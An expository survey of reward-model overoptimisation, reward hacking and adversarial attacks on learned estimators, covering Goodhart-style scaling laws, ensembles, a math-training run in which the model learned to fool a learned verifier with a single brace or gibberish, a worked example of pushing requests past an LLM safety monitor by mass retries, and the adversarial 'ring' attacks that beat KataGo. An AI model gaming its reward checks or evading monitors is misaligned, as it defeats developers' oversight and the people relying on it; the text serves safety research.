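The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it can be calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. A separate curve in d = √KL fitted the gold scores for each method, with the original model's gold score set to zero. The rest of this table is derived from the two curves by calculus.

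| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Peak | d = α/2β | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Score at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain used up | at 4 times the KL of the peak | at 7.4 times the KL of the peak |

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In an invented example of best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses, and then declines. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

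Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve for best-of-n sampling from data with up to 1,000 responses per request, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline began later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were little better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one of 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

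KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy's score instead. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) found that newer training methods also use KL divergence less efficiently than best-of-n sampling. It gives an exact formula for the largest gain in reward that a given KL divergence allows. In its tests, best-of-n sampling came close to that limit, while three common training methods stayed well below it.

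The optimiser's curse explains only part of these results. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, then a rise of 1 in the proxy's score comes with an average rise of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

in the gold score. With equal variances, half of every apparent improvement is real. The gold score would then lag behind the proxy's, but it would never fall. The observed fall requires errors that depend on the response. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation eventually produces answers much longer than any the proxy has seen, where extra length no longer helps.

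The problem also appears in methods that train the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the gold scores of all possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given request with probability p. If the training data contain M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in gold score satisfies

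gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The two terms in the minimum come from two separate arguments.

1. **The KL limit.** A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity f under the optimised model by K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original model. Let f be t times the gold score minus its mean, for some t > 0. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is then t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
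2. **The data limit.** M comparisons mention at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The best that anyone can do is to find the highest of about 2pM normal variables, and its expected value is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The second argument, like the optimiser's curse, relies on the expected maximum of many normal variables. Here that quantity is the largest real gain a perfect ranking could deliver, rather than the size of the error. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method for choosing the comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

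To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests. They fitted a + b · f(M) to the results for several functions f. The table gives the share of the variation that each fit explained for the smallest proxy.

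| Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| Noisy (a third of the labels changed) | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for this proxy, because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M.

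The theory is a weaker guide than the fits suggest. It assumes that a reward model learns nothing from a comparison about responses outside the data, but a reward model is meant to generalise to new responses. All the test responses were new, so every gain in the experiment came from generalisation, which the theory leaves out except insofar as p stands in for it. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to locate each peak, and a developer without a gold model would have to guess when to stop.

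If the law holds, developers can let K grow like ln(pM) as they collect more data. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is roughly ln n, so the number of responses they can usefully search grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Going from 500 relevant comparisons to 500,000 supports a search through about a thousand times as many responses, but it raises the ceiling on the gain by only 41 percent, from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. Doubling the ceiling would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

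The formula limits the average gain but not the harm from an individual response. A system could reach that limit and still occasionally produce something dangerous that the proxy scores highly. The formula also does not predict the decline beyond the peak that Gao and colleagues observed, since the gain can fall any distance below an upper bound that has stopped rising.

### Why a KL limit can fail

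Developers usually restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence. Under this penalty the ideal optimised model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/λ )

where r(y) is the proxy's score. If the proxy overrates one response by an amount e, the response becomes exp(e/λ) times more probable relative to the others than it should be. For e = 1, that factor is 2.7 with λ = 1 and about 22,000 with λ = 0.1. This is the mechanism behind a result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues: the damage from errors in the proxy grows exponentially with their size and with 1/λ. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence.

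A limit on KL divergence is supposed to keep the system close to the original model, where the proxy is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Their proof describes a system that copies the original model almost always. With a small probability c/t, it produces a response with a score above some very high value t. These rare responses raise the average score by about c or more, since c/t times t is c. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

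(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(t) )

where P(t) is the original model's probability of exceeding t. The table gives the cost of raising the average score by at least 10, for scores with a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and for scores with a standard normal distribution.

| t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

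If the scores have a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original model approaches zero as the responses become rarer and more extreme, so no KL limit above zero prevents this behaviour. If the extreme scores are errors, the system gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than the original model. The behaviour would also be hard to notice, because the system acts normally in all but one case in 100,000.

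Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of responses from an ordinary chatbot looked approximately normal. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as from choosing the best of 1.7 million responses. The two models' scores therefore appear to have light tails, though no search can cover all possible texts.

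Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation raises true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed *and* independent of quality. They also give an example in which light-tailed errors depend on quality and the gain disappears. Suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre responses, with a quality between −1 and 1, the proxy adds an error with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is exact. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response whose quality is really that high, so as the required score rises, the average true quality falls back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains the decline in the earlier experiments.

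Bounding the score rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If a score always lies between 0 and 1, as an estimated probability of harm does, its average can change by at most √(KL/2). This limit is a useful 0.1 at a KL divergence of 0.02, but above 2 it exceeds the score's whole range and rules nothing out. Best-of-10 sampling reaches 1.4. Bounding also discards information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues mention financial trading, where an agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a gigantic one.

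### Averaging several reward models

Since selection favours whatever a particular reward model overrates, developers can score each response with several models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much this helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

v = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

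If the errors also have light enough tails, the estimator overestimates the highest-scoring of K responses by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any error shared by every response to the request. With σ = 1 and 1,000 responses, this gives the following limits.

| Reward models | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

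If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of models is only as good as averaging two independent ones. Averaging removes the errors particular to each model but leaves the errors they share, which the optimiser then exploits.

As with the ensembles of probes and value networks, disagreement among the models cannot expose an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic of the scores can either. Suppose all the models overrate confident-sounding answers by one point. Their scores would be the same if those answers really were one point better and the models were right. Only an outside measurement of quality can distinguish the two cases. Noise in that measurement looks like an error that all the models share, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two measurements with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

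*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared taking the mean score with two cautious rules, taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. In best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimisation, whereas the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects such rules to the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning.

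These results came from small reward models, and other researchers found errors that ensembles did not remove. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) report in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles work better when their members differ from the start of pretraining (the first phase, when a language model learns from general text) than when they differ only in the later training on preferences. But even in the more varied ensembles, every member rewarded some of the same bad habits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, it leads to the same result as the gold model if its members' errors are unbiased. Training the members on the same flawed labels would violate that condition.

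### Misranked plans and the safe horizon

A planner can also search with a learned *world model*, a network that predicts what state will follow each action. The planner simulates many policies (rules for choosing actions) and adopts the one with the highest predicted value. The predicted values do not have to be accurate as long as they rank the policies correctly, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even correct ranking is almost never possible.

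The theorem concerns two models of the same task, one of which can be the real world. Unless either model is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are *equivalent* (they rank all policies in the same order), there are two policies A and B such that A is better in the real world but B scores higher under the learned model. The theorem holds for tasks with finitely many states and actions, on any set of policies that contains some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities.

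The proof compares the directions of policy change that increase the true value and the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, a small step raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the step form a misranked pair. If the directions are the same at every policy where both slopes are nonzero, the two models rank all policies alike, which the theorem excludes. The hard part is proving that matching directions imply matching rankings, which relies on the value being a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The same reasoning covers reward functions. It also applies to policies close to the best one, so a planner that ignores bad policies can still face misranked pairs.

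The theorem says nothing about how large the misrankings are, so the paper adds a tolerance ε. A pair counts only if the true values differ by more than ε in one direction and the predicted values by more than ε in the other. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's prediction of the next state and the truth. With a discount factor γ, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. No pair exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

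H = ½ · ( 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) )

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

A model ten times as accurate therefore allows a horizon only about three times as long. An effective horizon of 60 steps, one for each decision in a one-minute ACAS Xu encounter, would require an error of at most 0.0003, even for the worst state and action. The bound is tight, so some models misrank policies by more than ε just beyond the safe horizon, but many others would do much better.

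*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare misrankings are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. In many cases there is good reason to agree. Within the safe horizon, the model's value for any policy is off by at most ε, so the policy it ranks first is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The large ACAS Xu network was also slightly safer than the table in simulation, despite its wrong advisories.

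The objection is much weaker when the difference between two policies is a small chance of disaster. With a horizon of 11 and rewards of at most 1 per step, a crash that ends all future reward lowers the total by at most 11. A policy that crashes in 9 percent of runs therefore loses at most 0.99, which is within a tolerance of 1. The model could rank it above an otherwise identical policy that never crashes, and the guarantee would still hold. Even if large errors are rare, a planner that searches through several million policies may well find the one in a million that is badly overrated.

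### Rules and learned verifiers in mathematics

Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics problems can directly compare a strict check with a learned one. Each problem has a reference answer. A *rule-based verifier* is a program that uses fixed rules to compare the model's final answer with the reference, and the model receives a reward if they match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on answers from a strong model. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct, so their equivalent of a false safe was very rare. But they rejected about 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because of the format, as when a model writes "180 minutes" and the reference is "3 hours". On the hardest set of problems, they rejected 22 percent of correct answers.

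A language model can recognise that the two durations are equal, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a learned verifier rechecks every answer that the rules reject. They used each verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter model and measured the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier | Precision and recall on answers the rules rejected | Fooled by an empty symbol | Best average score |
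|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 68% and 49% | 23.6% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 73% and 62% | 29.5% | 55.6 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. The general model improved the result by 2.3 points, so the rules' false alarms had been lowering it. Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on the test set, but after about 450 rounds of training, the reward suddenly rose while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The model under training had learned that the verifier would accept a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, and its mathematical performance then collapsed.

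The test set had contained ordinary attempts at the problems, so the verifier's accuracy on it did not show how it would judge gibberish. Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers. The general model was nearly as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, although they had trained with it without problems. They suspect that the model being trained was not capable enough to find the weakness. If so, the same verifier could fail when training a stronger model.

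Some learned verifiers were much more robust. xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted an empty symbol in only 0.2 percent of cases. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgment throughout. Written reasoning may make the verdict easier to sway with a misleading answer, but the verifiers also differed in their training, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

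The rules were never exploited in these runs, but they check only whether the final answer matches the expected one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that such a check gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A developer who wants sound reasoning is therefore using an exact check of the final answer to estimate whether the reasoning is sound.

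## Opponents who search for the estimator's mistakes

Huang and colleagues' verifier wrongly accepted gibberish from a language model, which had found it by trial and error because training rewarded anything the verifier accepted. An *adversary* deliberately looks for inputs that the estimator gets wrong. Someone who tries to get a request for a cyberattack past Gemini's monitor is an adversary, and so is a program trained to beat one particular opponent.

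### Goal, access and budget

A *threat model* describes the adversary a system has to withstand, including what they want, what they can see and do, and what limits they face, such as a number of attempts or an amount of computation. A *white-box* attacker has the network's weights. A *gray-box* attacker can run the network on any input and read the output, while a *black-box* attacker sees only what the finished system does.

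An attacker can make rare errors common by choosing the inputs. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful request in a million, and an attacker submits n variations of a request, each with that chance of getting through. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is 95 percent for three million attempts. At a thousandth of a cent per attempt, that costs 30 dollars. The attacker can then reuse the successful version, which raises the monitor's error rate on the attacker's requests from one in a million to 100 percent. Average accuracy therefore shows at most how long a blind search would take, and an attacker who learns from near misses needs far fewer attempts.

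For game-playing programs, the worst case has a standard measure. The *exploitability* of a program π is

max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against π, and v is the result under perfect play by both sides. If the players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible, v is a win rate of 50 percent. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, but any successful attack gives a lower bound. An opponent that wins 97 percent of its games shows that the program's exploitability is at least 47 points out of a possible 50.

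The amount of computation an attacker needs matters too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a program's *training-compute robustness* as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more search than the program. For a share of 50 percent, this can't exceed the computation used to train the program, since a program wins half its games against a copy of itself. A white-box attacker can copy the weights and do no training. An attack is therefore informative only if the adversary takes much less computation to train than the victim did or wins much more than half its games.

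### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network on any position but could not read its weights. During a game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, as they do in a program that people download and run.

1. Start with a small network with random weights, which almost always loses.
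2. Let it play against the frozen KataGo, and train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent plays as the adversary itself does.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version, and eventually let KataGo search more before each move.

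The prediction in step 3 is imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's own search. Simulating that search exactly would multiply the adversary's computation by the size of the search, and the less demanding approximation worked well enough.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the literal scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. But repeating the training against the patched program produced a second adversary with an entirely different strategy.

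| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Second adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one simulation in KataGo's tree search. The adversary used only 600 visits per move. The first two rows are for the patched program and the last two for the original. The original lost 97.3 percent of its games against the adversary at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

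The second adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). Wang and colleagues put this at 14.0 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher figure for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10 percent.

### The ring of stones

In Go, the opponent captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

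The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the last empty points beside it and removes the whole ring from the board. KataGo could usually prevent this by capturing the small group first. Tseng and colleagues call that capture trivial for a human, since the small group has few empty points around it and the adversary cannot defend it.

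For most of such a game, KataGo's value network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate stays high even many moves after KataGo's position is beyond saving. By then a loss is certain, so the estimate is nearly as far from the true value as it can be. A safeguard designed to request help whenever the estimate was close to 50 percent would not have been triggered.

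Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The network's internal values were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th a few channels differed sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same channels.

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to most amateurs. Its moves are useful only if the opponent ignores the threat to the ring, and an opponent who deals with the threat wins easily. Searching beyond 600 visits does not improve the adversary's results and may make them worse. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, so a rating system that gives each player a single number for strength cannot predict all three results.

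People can also use the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. This was a black-box attack, and the researchers needed access only to a similar open program to prepare it. The adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

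### Why more search did not remove the blunder

KataGo can save the ring if its search reaches the capture early enough. More visits make that more likely, which explains the adversary's lower win rate at ten million visits.

But the capture may be many moves ahead. *Vision transformer*, a page on the same website, describes a game in which a similar adversary beat another Go program. The adversary had finished its inner group by move 49, and its opponent completed the ring at move 248. The ring could not be saved from move 283 onward, but the adversary did not capture it until move 335, 52 moves later.

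Suppose each turn offers only three plausible moves. A search of 4,096 visits can then cover every sequence of about seven moves. A search of ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, can cover every sequence of about fourteen moves, which is only twice the depth.

A real search follows some lines much further, but it uses the same network to choose them. The network's error therefore affects both which lines the search examines and how it evaluates the positions at the end of them. If the network rates the adversary's position as hopeless after every reply, its estimates give the search no reason to concentrate on the replies that close in on the ring. The policy network may also assign those replies a low probability.

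As a benchmark for how much search should help, Tseng and colleagues suggest the rate at which a program's results improve with extra search against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. Against their strongest adversaries, all the defended programs they tested improved more slowly than that.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play training games from positions with such rings. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended versions, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

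Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had this defence and tested two defences of their own. In the first, *iterated adversarial training*, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The second was a new program that used a different kind of network, a *transformer*.

| Program | Wins of the original adversary | After retraining, 4,096 visits | After retraining, 65,536 visits | Adversary's total training, GPU-days | Share of the program's own training |
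|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97% | – | – | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with ring positions | 0% | 75% | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent at most | 59% | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | – | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

Each defence looks successful in the second column, so a developer who tested only against the known attack would have concluded that the problem was solved.

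The defences did increase the training that attacks required. The adversary used against the nine-round program needed 3.3 times as much training as the original adversary, and still won less often. But these totals include the training of earlier adversaries that the attackers reused. Tseng and colleagues started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023, and needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo. That is less than 1 percent of the compute used to train that program.

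During the nine rounds, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the current adversary, and KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of these games at 256 visits. Each new adversary then changed the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it. A person would barely notice the differences and would find every version about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary against the final KataGo, starting from an early adversary that did not yet use rings. It learned a ring attack and won 81 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, using 5 percent as much compute as KataGo's training. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had some effect when KataGo could search more.

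Making the program more robust also made it weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66 percent of its games against the nine-round version when both programs used 4,096 visits.

One of the retrained attackers used a "gift" attack instead of rings and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more, presumably because the consequences come within a few moves.

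Tseng and colleagues built the transformer program to test an explanation for the ring blunder. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used *convolutional* networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that might fail on a large ring. A transformer can relate any point on the board directly to any other. The new program learned entirely from games against itself and won two of three games against professionals, yet the retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary used more than four times as much training compute as the program in total, but most of that went to its original training. The retraining took only about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the program.

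This rules out convolution as the sole cause, although the type of network may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with alternating convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games of the original adversary, the measured probability that the attack would work was 23.9 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for a purely convolutional network. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, so their result can be compared only with the second column of the table.

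### Inherent flaws or missing training

In an interview with the Go teaching site Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. KataGo also gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This claim concerns ordinary games, and KataGo was already superhuman at those when the first adversary beat it.

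One interpretation of this history is that any learned evaluation will have such holes. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, and no network of practical size can be right about all of them. Wu describes how even ordinary races between two groups to capture each other involve many cases, which depend on the number of empty points around each group, the size of its eyes, the order of captures and sometimes a third or fourth group. Training on more examples of rings teaches the network to judge most of them correctly, but it will still get some combinations wrong.

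This argument shows that errors exist, but not that an attacker can find them easily. Limited capacity also doesn't explain the ring blunder, since amateurs far less skilled than KataGo avoid it. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if an ordinary skilled person could not take over at any point in a game and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met this standard.

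The other interpretation is that the training is at fault. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to learn about rings unless one side tries to exploit them, and neither does. Wu's explanation of the error fits this account. In ordinary positions, an eye usually fails to protect a group if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that fail this test can still keep the group alive. Training does not correct this rule of thumb because it is usually right and rings are rare in the training games.

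An estimator can make mistakes on rare patterns even when no opponent is searching for those mistakes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) used an exact search to solve a difficult problem in which a player first lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures stones in return. A value network gave badly wrong evaluations of positions in that problem, and the study suggests that the pattern may be too rare in the training data.

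If training is at fault, methods that look for weaknesses during training should help, and to some extent they do. In *self-play*, where a program learns from games against itself, strategies can cycle, with each new one beating the last but reopening an older weakness. *GARIP* (2026) keeps the program close to a running average of its own past strategies, and measures success by training a new opponent against the finished program. It made programs harder to exploit in games where plain self-play cycles, such as Connect Four and Othello. In a game where plain self-play does not cycle, the program it produced was already the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25 percent of games against it.

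*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied population of opponents also gave partial protection in a fighting game. Almost all the programs trained this way were harder to exploit than the one trained as a single player. But a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

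The evidence favours missing training as the cause of the ring blunder, but it is much weaker evidence that better training would remove such blunders with an acceptable amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues tried to train KataGo for the worst case over nine rounds and failed, but nine adversaries are a small sample of the possible attacks. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so more efficient ways of generating attacks might change the outcome. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Methods that search directly for a strategy no opponent can beat on average have worked in poker and in the board game Stratego, and Tseng and colleagues propose trying them in Go.

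Better training cannot remove one theoretical limit on filters that screen requests to a language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can reliably screen out harmful requests. The proof shows that such models exist, but whether any model now in use is one of them is an open question.

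## Keeping the exact check for part of the work

Training KataGo against known attacks made new attacks harder to find but did not rule them out. Designers can instead accept that an estimator will make mistakes and run the exact check on a part of the problem where it is feasible. The part they choose determines which of the lost guarantees they regain.

### Storing the known errors

If engineers have the exact answers in a table, they can find every mistake a network makes and store the corrections. Christensen and colleagues call the combination of a network and its stored corrections a *Safety Net*. In August 2026 they published versions for two open-source systems, HorizontalCAS (HCAS), which advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS), which advises climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer had designed both systems as simplified stand-ins for early versions of ACAS X (*Guaranteeing Safety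 for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019).

1. Train a set of small networks to predict the table's best advisory: 40 networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS, each for a different part of the table.
2. Run the networks on every grid state and compare each advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, store the state and the correct advisory in a table of exceptions.
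4. In flight, round the measured state to the nearest grid state and look it up among the exceptions. Run the network only if it is not there.

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same data. Although this would normally be a serious error, it does no harm here because rounding ensures that the networks never receive an input from outside the grid.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
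|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (calculated from the rows above) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system, called a Safety Net, gives the table's advisory in every grid state. Its correctness therefore doesn't depend on which states are common in service, and an opponent can't find a grid state where the advisory is wrong. With a badly trained network, the system would be just as correct but would need more exceptions. The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers to bound how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data, and for a Safety Net that difference is zero.

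The memory savings are less certain, because Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets with a table for a much larger system. The Safety Nets total 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, which makes them about 860 and 18 times smaller than the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs. But HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers only 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would have 1.2 billion states. At the same error rate, each network would have about 4 million exceptions instead of about 190.

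For the simplified systems, a plain list of the best advisories would do the same job. At one byte per state, it would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format for the exceptions to shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. The study shows that the method gives correct advisories, but a saving over simpler storage has yet to be demonstrated at full scale.

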